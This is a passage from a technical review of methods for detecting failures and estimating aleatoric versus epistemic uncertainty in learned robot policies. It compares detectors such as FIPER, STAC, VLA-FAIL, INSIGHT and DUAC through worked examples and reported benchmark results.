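FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy. Compared with entropy alone, it flagged fewer successful runs and caught the same share of failures. Most of this gain comes from the chair task, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.96, but that task had only 20 test runs, so the improvement reflects a few runs. On the pretzel task, also with 20 runs, balanced accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.85. On the three simulated tasks, which had 1,500 test runs in total, it rose by at most 0.01.

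The novelty condition probably makes so little difference in simulation because it is usually met, so it blocks few false alarms. When Römer and colleagues let either score trigger the alarm, using the same type of threshold as in the table, the detector flagged 95% of successful runs. Entropy alone flagged 44%, so novelty must have exceeded its threshold in at least about half of them.

Waiting for both scores can also delay the alarm. On the pretzel task, entropy alone and FIPER both caught every failure, but the average alarm came after 13% of the time limit with entropy alone and 33% with FIPER. In return, FIPER lowered the share of successful runs flagged only from 36% to 30%.

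The tests show only indirectly how many failures FIPER misses by ignoring confident ones. On Sorting, the novelty score alone caught 92% of failures and FIPER caught 75%, so at least 17% of the failures triggered the novelty alarm but not the combined one. On Stacking, the novelty score caught 98% and FIPER caught 84%. Some of the extra detections may say little about the novelty score's ability to recognize failure, because it also flagged 74% of the successes on Sorting. Römer and colleagues do not report how many of the missed failures combined high novelty with low entropy, so the size of the third group in the four-way table is unknown.

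The drawback of requiring both scores to trigger together is clearer with stricter thresholds. FIPER's best results use a threshold that changes over time, which the guarantee on false alarms does not cover. This partly explains why it flagged 35% of successes when the target was between 1% and 10%, although the changed scenes would have weakened any guarantee. With a constant threshold, for which the guarantee holds in unchanged scenes, FIPER flagged 13% of successes but caught only 59% of failures. An alarm on either score caught 93% of failures with the same type of threshold. About a third of the failures therefore triggered one score without triggering both together, but the comparison does not show which one.

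The detector needs no failed runs, but Römer and colleagues used the test results, including failures, to choose the window length and threshold type for every method. They chose two window lengths for FIPER and one for each competing method, which may have given FIPER a small advantage.

### Comparing successive plans

A robot that predicts several future actions usually carries out only the first few before it plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. On Push-T, for example, the policy predicts 16 actions and carries out eight, so the last eight actions of one plan cover the same period as the first eight of the next. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) use this overlap to detect erratic behaviour with a measure called statistical temporal action consistency (STAC).

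At each planning step, STAC samples a batch of action chunks and compares their distribution with the previous batch's over the timesteps that both cover. It adds up these differences from the start of the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set using successful runs. The method assumes that large changes between successive plans tend to precede failure, a hypothesis that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also sets out.

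The table applies this to the box and the vase, using the KL divergence of the new plan from the old one as the difference.

| Situation | Old plan, left / right | New plan, left / right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still undecided at the box | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 |
| Settling on the left route | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Switching from left to right | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 2.65 |
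| Moving confidently towards the vase | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0 |

A stable choice between two routes adds nothing to the score, although its entropy is 0.69. Switching routes adds more than five times as much as settling on one. This difference is useful when the robot is close to the box, where a switch can cause a collision. But a harmless switch made well before the box adds just as much. A necessary change of plan might too, for instance when someone moves the object the robot is reaching for.

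The score also rises when the policy settles on a route, which is Römer and colleagues' main objection. The plans just before and just after the policy settles can differ greatly, even in a successful run. Calibration runs that contain such moments raise the threshold. In the FIPER tests, STAC caught only 9% of failures on Sorting, 35% on Stacking and 49% on Push-T, all tasks with several valid ways to act.

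Agia and colleagues report a much better result for STAC on Push-T, a balanced accuracy above 0.90, compared with 0.71 in the FIPER tests. Römer and colleagues used recorded Push-T runs from the earlier study but added up the differences over only 15 planning steps. Failed runs last longer, which raises totals counted from the start of a run. This cannot explain all of STAC's lead in the earlier study, because Agia and colleagues added up the competing detectors' scores in the same way and those detectors did worse.

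In another simulated task, two robots closed a box. When the experimenters changed the box's size, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs. STAC caught 99% of the failures and flagged 7% of the successes. Using the variance of the policy's outputs instead flagged no successes but caught only 28% of the failures.

Like entropy, STAC can miss failures when the policy is confidently wrong. In tests where the policies mostly failed while following a consistent plan, it caught 44% of the failures. Agia and colleagues therefore combine it with a general vision-language model, which uses the camera video and a description of the task to classify whether the robot is making progress. The combined system, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either part detects a failure. It caught 93% of the failures in those tests, while the false-alarm rate rose by seven percentage points.

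The video check is slower. The model that Agia and colleagues used in 2024 took 14 seconds on average to respond. They accept this delay because a robot that is stuck or drifting usually needs less urgent help than one moving erratically.

### Raising an alarm on either signal

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a novelty score with a consistency score and needs only one action sample per planning step. Like Sentinel, it raises an alarm when either score is too high. It uses the two scores to catch different kinds of failure, whereas FIPER uses its second score to confirm the first.

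VLA-FAIL measures novelty from the features in the last layer before the policy outputs its actions. These features also depend on the random noise from which a flow-matching policy starts, so the detector uses the same noise sample for every observation. For each future action in the chunk, it computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features over the fine-tuning data. At runtime it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance of the current features x:

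d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 2 contributes 16 when the feature's standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.25 when it is 4. The novelty score is the largest distance among the future actions, so one unusual prediction is enough to raise it. Because the comparison uses the fine-tuning data, a box that appears in the demonstrations counts as familiar even if no calibration run included it.

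The consistency score compares the unused part of the last plan with the start of the new one. It averages the differences between the planned hand positions and divides them by the extent of the planned movement, because a small disagreement matters more when the robot is working slowly and precisely. Seligmann and colleagues then smooth the score, since successful robots also change their plans occasionally:

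smoothed score = 0.9 × previous smoothed score + 0.1 × new score

If the score starts at zero, one disagreement of size 1 raises it to 0.10, while ten in a row raise it to 0.65.

Using a single sample saves computation but loses some of STAC's ability to recognize a stable distribution. Suppose the policy picks one of two routes at random each time it plans at the box. The distribution does not change, so STAC records no difference, but two successive samples take different routes half the time.

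Seligmann and colleagues suggest that a single sample may still cause fewer false alarms while a policy is choosing. Their score compares a new plan only with the one the robot has started to carry out, not with all the alternatives. This would work if the first few movements settle the route.

They tested two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5, on six real tasks with roughly 80 runs each and on LIBERO-Plus. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of failures caught. A perfect detector scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about the failure rate, so the figures are comparable only within a column. Each real-task figure is the average of the six separate results.

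| Detector | X-VLA, real tasks | X-VLA, LIBERO-Plus | π0.5, real tasks | π0.5, LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| STAC | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Feature distance alone | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Single-sample consistency alone | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| VLA-FAIL (either signal) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Single-sample consistency alone does at least as well in every column as it does combined with feature distance. Seligmann and colleagues emphasize that the combination is more dependable on individual tasks. With X-VLA on the real drawer task, for example, consistency scored 0.83, feature distance 0.90 and the combination 0.91.

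Feature distance can also give an earlier warning. On LIBERO-Plus, adding it lowered a combined measure of delay and false alarms (lower is better) from 0.27 to 0.18 for X-VLA. For π0.5, the measure barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.47.

In one of the real tasks, which involved cups, the demonstrations showed several valid ways to act. Single-sample consistency outperformed action-chunk entropy on this task with both policies, scoring 0.97 against 0.89 for X-VLA and 0.60 against 0.41 for π0.5. This fits the idea that changes of plan are a better warning than the number of options. But the experiment did not separate errors made where several actions were valid from other errors, and STAC's results vary too much between columns to show that consistency is reliable in general.

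VLA-FAIL adds little to planning time, which rose from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 for π0.5. Feature distance also detects some confident failures that consistency misses, such as when a robot repeats the same unsuccessful movement. However, Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a failure when both the features and the actions look normal, for instance when the robot confidently ignores its instruction.

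### When novelty is harmless

The main objection to novelty scores is that many unfamiliar scenes are safe. A new tablecloth changes much of the camera image, but the robot may carry the cup past the box as well as before. In the experiment with the resized box, Agia and colleagues tested three detectors that compared encodings of the scene with encodings from successful runs. All three flagged every successful run with a resized box.

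Römer and colleagues reply that a detector should use the policy's own encoding instead of the raw image. The encoder is trained with the policy, so it should discard details that don't matter for the task. In their tests, novelty scores based on raw images performed much worse. But one of the three detectors that flagged every successful run also used the policy's encoder. If every demonstration used the same tablecloth, training does little to teach the encoder to ignore a different one.

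They also found that average novelty was lower in successful runs with changed scenes than in failed runs with unchanged scenes, so the score reflects more than the scene change. The two groups still overlap, since the novelty score alone flagged 55% of successful runs.

FIPER avoids false alarms from harmless novelty mainly by also requiring high entropy. If the tablecloth leaves the policy confident, FIPER raises no alarm. But the vase can also produce high novelty and low entropy, so no rule based only on these two scores can ignore the tablecloth and still catch the vase. FIPER misses the vase, while a rule that raises an alarm when either score is high flags the tablecloth too. Römer and colleagues suggest this more sensitive rule when a failure could injure someone or damage something expensive.

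Seligmann and colleagues agree that novelty does not always cause failure. Their features come from just before the action output, where a tablecloth may have less influence than in the image encoding. But if the tablecloth still pushes the feature distance above the threshold, VLA-FAIL raises an alarm even when the robot's plans are consistent.

More information about the change could help separate the two cases. *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes a detector that predicts the type of change from the first observation and the instruction, then combines that prediction with features of the policy's actions and internal state to predict whether the run will fail. Such a detector could learn that some types of change are usually harmless, but it would need examples of both successful and failed runs.

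## Whether one policy can reveal which kind of uncertainty it has

If a single policy could separate the two kinds of uncertainty, engineers would not need a second network or a novelty detector. Its action probabilities are not enough, because disagreement among demonstrators and the policy's own lack of knowledge can produce the same probabilities. Researchers have looked instead at the raw scores behind the probabilities, at how a flow-matching policy generates a movement, and at second answers from experts.

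### The same probabilities from two causes

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses coins to illustrate the problem. A well-trained predictor might give heads a probability of 50% because the coin is fair, or because the predictor cannot distinguish two coins with opposite biases.

The same can happen at the box. Suppose the policy gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each. In one dataset, the demonstrators split evenly in every scene. In another, they always carried cups with red lids to the left and cups with blue lids to the right, for a good reason, but the network has not learned to use the lid's colour. In both datasets, half the recordings go left among the scenes that the network treats as alike, so the same probabilities give the lowest loss it can reach, 0.69 nats. The policy has nothing left to learn about the choice in the first case, but picks the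 wrong side half the time in the second. Entropy, the highest probability and any other score computed from these probabilities are the same in both cases.

The training loss does not reveal which kind of uncertainty a policy has either, because nobody knows how low the loss could go. A loss of 0.69 might be the minimum, or it might fall to zero once the network learns about lids. Johnson and colleagues cite a proof that, with one answer per input, we generally cannot tell how close a model's probabilities are to the true ones without assumptions about the true ones. Comparing several networks relies on the assumption that they will differ where knowledge is missing. That assumption fails if they all ignore the lids.

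This argument limits what a score can guarantee, but a score can still be useful, for example when action-chunk entropy happens to track how well the training data cover a scene.

### Evidence in the size of the logits

A token-based policy computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to obtain probabilities. This division removes the logits' overall size. *INSIGHT* tries to recover information from that size using a method from language-model research that treats large logits as a sign of plentiful evidence.

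The method takes the K largest logits, α_1 to α_K, as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible different sets of probabilities are. The larger the parameters, the more tightly the distribution concentrates on one set. With α_0 as the sum of the K logits, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty (AU) and epistemic uncertainty (EU) for one token are

AU = −Σ (α_k / α_0) · [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1)]

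EU = K / Σ (α_k + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large inputs. EU falls as the total evidence grows.

This approach is weak because adding the same constant to every logit changes the evidence but not the probabilities or the training loss. The constant multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which the division cancels. The table applies this to the box and the vase, assuming that only two tokens matter.

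| Situation | Logits | Probabilities | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2.0 and 2.0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Box, 8 added to each logit | 10.0 and 10.0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Vase | 4.9 and 2.0 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Vase, 8 added to each logit | 12.9 and 10.0 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

If the lower logit is 2.0 in both scenes, EU wrongly ranks the box above the vase. If the box's logits are 8 higher, the ranking is correct. The cross-entropy loss is the same in both cases. AU can also be misleading. In the last row it is close to 0.69, the value for an even choice, although the policy gives one direction a much higher probability. This happens because the formula uses the logits' shares (0.56 and 0.44) instead of the probabilities. Subtracting 3 from both logits in the first row would make them −1, and the formula for EU would divide by zero.

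A trained network's logits may still tend to be smaller overall in unfamiliar scenes. Initialization, regularization and the design of the last layer all influence their size. Any such pattern would be empirical, so engineers would have to check for it in each policy.

*INSIGHT* combines EU with other measures instead of using it alone as an alarm. For each token that π0-FAST generates, it records entropy, −log p for the chosen token, AU and EU. A transformer with about 300,000 parameters takes the sequence of these values for one action chunk and predicts whether the robot needs help.

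The experimenters trained it in two ways. For strong supervision, an expert labelled every planning step according to whether the predicted action contributed to the task. For weak supervision, they labelled only the outcome of each run, assuming that a successful run never needed help and a failed one needed it at least once. They then used a soft maximum to combine the scores of all steps into one prediction for the run, so that a single high-scoring step could account for a failure.

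A real robot arm in a toy kitchen carried out four tasks, such as lifting a carrot. The experimenters trained the detectors on runs from 160 familiar trials and also tested them on 469 trials with new object positions, orientations or objects. The table compares the predictions with the expert's labels. F1 is a single score that combines precision and recall. The last row is calculated from the other results, which imply that the robot needed help in about 27% of steps in familiar scenes and 43% in changed ones.

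| Detector | Accuracy, familiar | F1, familiar | Accuracy, changed | F1, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, strong supervision | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Transformer, weak supervision | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Conformal threshold on entropy | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Asking for help at every step | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

In familiar scenes, strong supervision works well and clearly outperforms an entropy threshold. In changed scenes, where missing knowledge matters most, the share of help-needing steps it catches falls from 78% to 43%, and its F1 is lower than that of a detector that always asks for help. Its accuracy is still higher than that detector's because it makes far fewer unnecessary requests. Weak supervision does better when judged by the outcomes of whole runs, with an F1 of 0.75 in familiar scenes and 0.69 in changed ones.

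*INSIGHT* does not report a test with AU and EU removed, so its results do not show whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty helped. The transformer learned from labels which patterns precede trouble, and it could have learned this from entropy and −log p alone. *INSIGHT* also does not compare AU with the demonstrators' actual variety, or EU with the coverage of the training data.

One result suggests that the inputs are fairly stable. The experimenters applied detectors trained on the real arm to LIBERO-10 runs from a separately fine-tuned copy of π0-FAST. A detector trained with strong supervision on all the real trials had an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for one trained in the simulation. The transfer would probably have been worse if the transformer relied heavily on the size of the logits and that size had drifted between the two copies. But both copies came from the same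 pre-trained model, and the transformer may have relied mostly on the other two numbers.

### Bends in the path from noise to action

A flow-matching policy has no action logits, but the path it follows from noise to a movement might contain similar information. At stage s, the velocity points from the partly finished chunk x towards m, the average of all the actions that could still result from x:

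v(x, s) = (m(x, s) − x) / (1 − s)

If only one action is possible, m stays fixed and the path is a straight line at constant speed. If the policy has learned two routes past the box, m starts out between them and moves towards one of them as the noise fades, so the path bends. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* proves that the velocity along the path changes only when m moves, and proposes a score called denoising acceleration:

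acceleration = T · Σ‖v_t − v_{t−1}‖ / Σ‖v_t‖

Here v_t is the velocity at step t and T is the number of steps. The policy already computes these velocities, so the score takes almost no extra computation. For a path of four equally long steps, the score is 0 if the path is straight and 1.41 if it makes one right-angled turn.

The published figures show a different pattern for each kind of uncertainty. When π0.5 moves its arm towards a mug, the paths are almost straight and end close together. When it is about to grasp the mug and could close the gripper now or later, the paths bend towards separate groups of actions. After unexpected collisions or jitter, the paths curve sharply and irregularly, and their endpoints scatter.

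A single number cannot preserve this difference. Acceleration adds up the changes in velocity, so three 27-degree turns give the same score as one 90-degree turn. According to the paper's appendix, the score depends on both multiple valid actions and the spread of a poorly fitted model. The mathematical argument also concerns the spread of the policy's own actions, whatever its cause.

The experimenters validated acceleration against that spread, which they measured by sampling several chunks for the same observation. The rank correlation was positive in all 12 combinations of policy and benchmark, ranging from 0.38 to 0.83. It was highest for π0.5 on a task in which a robot steers around obstacles, and acceleration there rose at points where several routes were open. The score therefore seems to be a substitute for repeated sampling that takes less computation, but it also seems to rise,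 as the spread does, when the robot has a harmless choice.

The contrast in the figures is also partly due to how the experimenters selected the examples. They trained a network on six conditions of a small artificial problem, held out three others as unfamiliar, and displayed the unfamiliar condition with the most strongly curved paths. Even so, an alarm based on the spread of endpoints would have ranked the condition with two valid actions highest, at 0.75, compared with 0.44 for the unfamiliar condition and 0.08 for the certain one.

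A detector that retained where and when a path bends might do better, and the paper suggests this as future work. But it could still miss a policy that confidently steers the robot toward the vase, because that path may be nearly straight.

Acceleration detects failures well for the resources it needs. Across eight combinations of four VLAs and two benchmarks, with about 10% false alarms, it caught an average of 66% of failures. The supervised detector from *SAFE* caught 68%, STAC 60%, and action-chunk entropy and FIPER 55% each. But the experimenters deliberately limited the competing methods' resources, and *SAFE* had only 16 successful and 16 failed runs to learn from. Acceleration's detection rate also varied from 40% to 87%. In one failure it missed, the robot turned on the wrong burner when it should have turned off another. Acceleration stayed low throughout because the policy had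 misinterpreted the task but was not uncertain about the movement.

### What remains uncertain once a route is chosen

A policy may have several routes to choose from and still be precise about each of them. Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, use this distinction to determine how many actions a robot should carry out before it plans again. Their method, DUAC, examines one chunk at a late stage of generation and estimates how much the finished action could still vary. The relevant identity is

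Cov(a) = E[Cov(a | a_τ)] + Cov(E[a | a_τ])

where a is the finished chunk and a_τ is the partly finished one at stage τ. The left side is the overall variety of the policy's actions. The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains, on average, once generation has reached stage τ. The second is the variety that the choice of path has already settled. Repeated sampling measures the left side, while DUAC estimates the remaining ambiguity from how the velocity field expands or contracts around the current path.

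Suppose a single number describes the robot's route, with the two routes past the box at −1 and 1. Within each route, the policy's actions have a standard deviation of 0.1. The table compares this policy with one that has learned only one route and one whose actions scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1.

| The policy's actions | Overall variance | Remaining at τ = 0.5 | Remaining at τ = 0.9 |
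|---|---|---|---|
| One precise route | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Two precise routes | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.006 |
| Wide scatter | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.012 |

The overall variance is nearly the same for two precise routes as for wide scatter. At τ = 0.9, the stage DUAC uses, the partly generated chunk already follows one route, so two routes score no higher than a single route, while wide scatter scores twice as high. Halfway through generation, two routes and wide scatter are still hard to tell apart.

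Ben-Ami and colleagues found this difference in a LIBERO-10 task in which π0.5 has to put two moka pots on a stove in either order. The entropy of 20 sampled chunks was much higher than on the other tasks, whereas DUAC's score was only slightly higher. Both methods make the robot replan where their score rises most sharply. The robot planned 49 times per run with DUAC and 58 times with entropy, and both methods succeeded in 75% of 100 runs. In a simulated kitchen, replacing entropy with DUAC raised the success rate for opening a double door from 36% to 62%. DUAC took 204 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 583 for the entropy method and 68 for the policy alone.

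These results make DUAC the best evidence that one policy can separate harmless variety from another form of uncertainty. But the ambiguity that remains along a path is not the same as missing knowledge. If demonstrators reached for a pot with slightly different movements, those differences raise DUAC's score, even though more data would not reduce them. The policy may also choose the wrong side of the vase and complete the movement precisely, which would put it in the first row of the table.

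DUAC's score does rise in some unfamiliar scenes. As Ben-Ami and colleagues moved the objects further from their usual positions, the success rate fell from 99.6% to 10.2% and the score rose at every stage they tested, most clearly at τ = 0.5. In the example above, a fork also looks most like wide scatter at τ = 0.5, so the stage that is most sensitive to changed positions may also be sensitive to valid choices.

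Another option is to train the policy to predict its own errors. Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, object that the diversity of sampled actions does not distinguish valid alternatives from unpredictable control. Their VLA outputs a variance along with each velocity. The training loss for each component is

½ · (v − u)² / σ² + ½ · log σ²

where u is the correct velocity in the training example, v is the prediction and σ² is the predicted variance. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, so the policy learns to predict large variances where its errors tend to be large. Early in generation at a fork, those errors include the difference between the two routes. The errors also come from training examples, so nothing ensures a large variance at the vase. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the variance does not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

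### Two expert answers to the same scene

Johnson and colleagues solve the coin problem by changing the training data. They collect two independent expert answers to each input and train a model to predict the first answer, then the second given the first. If the model's predictions already match how often experts give each answer to that input, the first answer does not help it predict the second. If the first answer does help, the model had failed to learn something about the input. They call this use of the first answer cheating, and they measure how much the model does it.

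For answer y, the missing knowledge is

V(y) = p(y) · [p(y | y) − p(y)]

where p(y) is the ordinary prediction and p(y | y) is the predicted probability that the second expert gives answer y if the first one did. A related confidence score is C(y) = p(y) / p(y | y). The table applies both to three datasets in which the policy gives left a probability of 0.5.

| Demonstrators | Second goes left if the first did | V | C |
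|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly in every scene | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 80% go left in half of the scenes, 20% in the others | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| All go left for red lids and right for blue | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the last dataset, the first answer reveals the colour of the lid, so the model can predict the second with certainty. V equals the average squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. If a model's predictions about pairs are calibrated, it chooses an action that no expert would take with a probability of at most 1 − C on average. That limit is 50% in the last row, which matches how often going left would be wrong.

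Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs that more than 50 people had labelled. The best version estimated its squared error at 0.054, and the true value was 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks had about the same true error, 0.053, but estimated it at 0.014. Scrambling the images to make them harder raised the ensemble's error to 0.148, but its estimate stayed at 0.014. A network trained to output Dirichlet parameters did even worse, with an estimate of 0.053 and a true error of 0.430. Explicitly training a network to report evidence, which π0-FAST's training does not do, therefore does not guarantee reliable estimates.

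In another of their experiments, closer to robotics, a model learned from expert paths across a simulated frozen lake with an unsafe patch that was visible to the model only some of the time. When the patch was hidden, C was low for paths that might cross it, so a rule that rejects paths with low C excluded them.

Robot datasets rarely contain suitable pairs, since almost every camera image comes with a single action. Collecting a second action is harder than collecting a second label for a photograph, because every object and the arm would need to be in the same place for both demonstrators. For moments in the middle of a task, someone would have to recreate the state the first demonstrator had reached. A simulator can restore a saved state exactly, so engineers could collect pairs more easily in simulation.

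The two answers must also be independent. If the same person demonstrates a scene twice and always goes left out of habit, the answers agree, and the method would treat the habit as a fact about the scene. Two samples from the policy can't replace two demonstrations, because both samples come from the same prediction and the first adds no information about the scene. Pairing demonstrations from similar scenes would be easier, but someone would have to decide which differences matter. If lid color affected the correct action but a red lid and a blue lid counted as the same scene, the difference between the two answers would look like free choice.

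Even perfect pairs would not solve the problem with the vase, because the guarantees apply to inputs that resemble the training data. Johnson and colleagues tested their error estimates on such images. In an unfamiliar scene, the network has to extrapolate how much the second answer depends on the first, just as it extrapolates the actions. Pairs can show whether a policy has overlooked something in familiar scenes, such as the lids, but a detector would still need a separate way to recognize unfamiliar scenes.

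### Disputes about the entropy decomposition

Researchers also dispute average entropy and mutual information, the usual measures of the two kinds of uncertainty. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues accept the mathematics of the decomposition but argue that its parts do not behave as such measures should.

One objection to using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty is that it can be lower under complete ignorance than under partial knowledge. Suppose one policy treats every share of demonstrators going left, from 0 to 1, as equally plausible. Another assigns a probability of 0.5 to all demonstrators going left and 0.5 to all going right. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for each side under both policies, so the total uncertainty is 0.69. The mutual information is 0.19 for the first policy and 0.69 for the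 second. Wimmer and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance, which is the first policy's case.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the measure is for. Mutual information measures how much one would learn about the next action by finding out the true share. Finding out the share would settle the action for the policy that assigns no probability to disagreement among demonstrators. For the other policy, the share might turn out to be near one half, which would leave the action uncertain. An engineer who wants to know whether more demonstrations would settle the robot's next action could reasonably accept this ranking. The variance of the plausible shares gives the same order, 0.08 and 0.25, so replacing entropy with variance would not answer the objection.

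The other main objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the entropy-based estimate of aleatoric uncertainty depends on the learner's beliefs, which may be wrong when the learner lacks knowledge. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the usual justification for the estimate: fixing one plausible model removes the epistemic uncertainty, so the model's entropy measures what is left, and this entropy is averaged over plausible models because the right one is unknown. Wimmer and colleagues agree that entropy is a natural measure when the true probabilities are known, but the average is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true aleatoric uncertainty. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) acknowledges this objection and, as its title indicates, works with uncertainty for each label.

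The vase example shows that the aleatoric part can be misleading. Two networks that extrapolate in opposite directions have a total uncertainty of 0.69 and an average entropy of 0.20, so the decomposition attributes 29% of the uncertainty to differences between demonstrators, even though no demonstrator encountered the vase. If they had, they might all have gone right to avoid the handle, and the true aleatoric uncertainty would have been zero.

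## Whether published tests measure the distinction

Most evaluations of a robot's uncertainty score check whether high scores coincide with failure, but this cannot show which kind of uncertainty the score measures. Suppose a robot drops a slippery cup in 40% of runs, however many demonstrations it has learned from, and its sampled actions vary widely whenever it reaches for that cup. Entropy then predicts failure without measuring missing knowledge. Conversely, the new tablecloth from the earlier example correctly raises a novelty score even if the robot works as well as before.

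Keller and colleagues raise the same problem for a common test that allows a model to decline uncertain cases. Success on the remaining cases improves whether the declined cases were unfamiliar or merely unpredictable. The researchers compared the existing scores with a new score that does not use the demonstrators' actions, to find out what the usual robot tests reward.

### A score that uses observations but no actions

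The new score, kernel variance, is a novelty score. It measures how well the training demonstrations cover the current observation, using features that the policy computes anyway. Let z be the features of the current observation and Z the stored features of N training observations. The similarity of two observations is

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by ℓ. The score is

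u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

where K holds the similarities among the training observations and λ is a small constant. This is the variance of a Gaussian process, a model of an unknown function that assumes similar inputs have similar outputs. The variance describes how much the function's value at z could still differ after someone has measured it at every training observation. It depends on where the measurements were taken and not on their results, so the formula contains no actions.

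With a single training observation, the score reduces to 1 − k²/(1 + λ). The table gives a few values for λ = 0.01.

| Training observations | Score |
|---|---|
| One, identical to the current scene | 0.01 |
| One, with similarity 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ten copies of that same observation | 0.75 |
| Two on opposite sides of the current scene, each with similarity 0.5 | 0.53 |
| None nearby | 1.00 |

Recording the same scene ten times hardly helps in a different scene, while one recording from another side lowers the score noticeably.

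The score at the box is the same whether all 50 demonstrators went left or 25 went each way, provided the features are the same. Variety among demonstrators therefore cannot raise the score directly. It can affect the score indirectly, because the policy learned its features by predicting actions, and because demonstrators who take different routes produce different observations later in the run.

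Keller and colleagues built two versions, a backbone head and an action head, for SmolVLA, the small flow-matching VLA that Römer and colleagues had used to test velocity-field disagreement. The backbone head uses features from the vision-language component. The action head uses features from the action expert at the ninth of its ten steps, always starting from the same noise. Neither head changes the policy or needs a second policy. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of GPU time with the backbone head, 8.9 minutes with the action head and 38.8 minutes with velocity-field disagreement.

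The score depends on what the features preserve, so if the network gives the vase almost the same features as the box, the score at the vase is close to zero. The score can also be low where the policy has learned the wrong thing. With the red and blue lids, for example, the recordings cover every scene but the policy ignores the colour. Keller and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say they chose the settings of the two heads through informal trials.

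### What the standard comparison rewards

Keller and colleagues repeated the LIBERO-10 experiment from the study of velocity-field disagreement, using that study's published code and three random seeds. As in the original, the policy had learned only three of the ten tasks at the start and received a few random demonstrations in each round. The researchers compared each task's average score with the policy's success rate before the first round and after the tenth.

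The table gives the rank correlations across the ten tasks, with the sign reversed so that 1 means a perfect ranking. The value for demonstration counts after ten rounds is calculated from the other two values in its row.

| Score | Average | Before new data | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel variance, backbone head | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Kernel variance, action head | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
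| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Spread of actions from the same noise, across models | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Distance between independently sampled actions | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Language-model token entropy | −0.09 | −0.21 | 0.03 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The kernel heads match velocity-field disagreement with only one policy, and action-chunk entropy does considerably worse. Small differences mean little because there were only ten tasks, and after ten rounds the result for velocity-field disagreement had a standard deviation of 0.27 across the three seeds.

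The language-model token entropy baseline from Römer and colleagues measures how well the backbone predicts its own input. Its poor result is not evidence about action tokens, because SmolVLA does not have them. A related score that uses only the words of the instruction did no better, at −0.14.

The last row of the table is a reference score that involves no estimate of uncertainty. It matters most for interpreting the other rows because it has the highest average correlation. Keller and colleagues gave each task the score 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of its demonstrations in the training data. A task without demonstrations scores 1, and one with 38, about the average for LIBERO-10, scores 0.03.

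Before receiving the new data, the policy succeeded in 70% to 88% of runs on the three tasks it had seen and almost always failed on the other seven. Any score that separates those two groups will correlate strongly with success, even if it cannot distinguish a good starting position from a bad one. Scores that tracked demonstration counts better also tracked success better, with a correlation across the study's nine scores of above 0.99 before the new data and 0.94 after ten rounds.

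At least in this experiment, action-chunk entropy can detect a task that is entirely new to the policy, but it is a poor guide to which of several partly learned tasks needs more data. Before the new data was added, the policy's sampled actions scattered more widely on the seven tasks it had never seen, so entropy had a rank correlation of 0.64 with missing demonstrations and could look like a measure of missing knowledge. After ten rounds, every task had at least a few demonstrations, and the correlation fell to 0.21, while the correlation for velocity-field disagreement was still 0.82.

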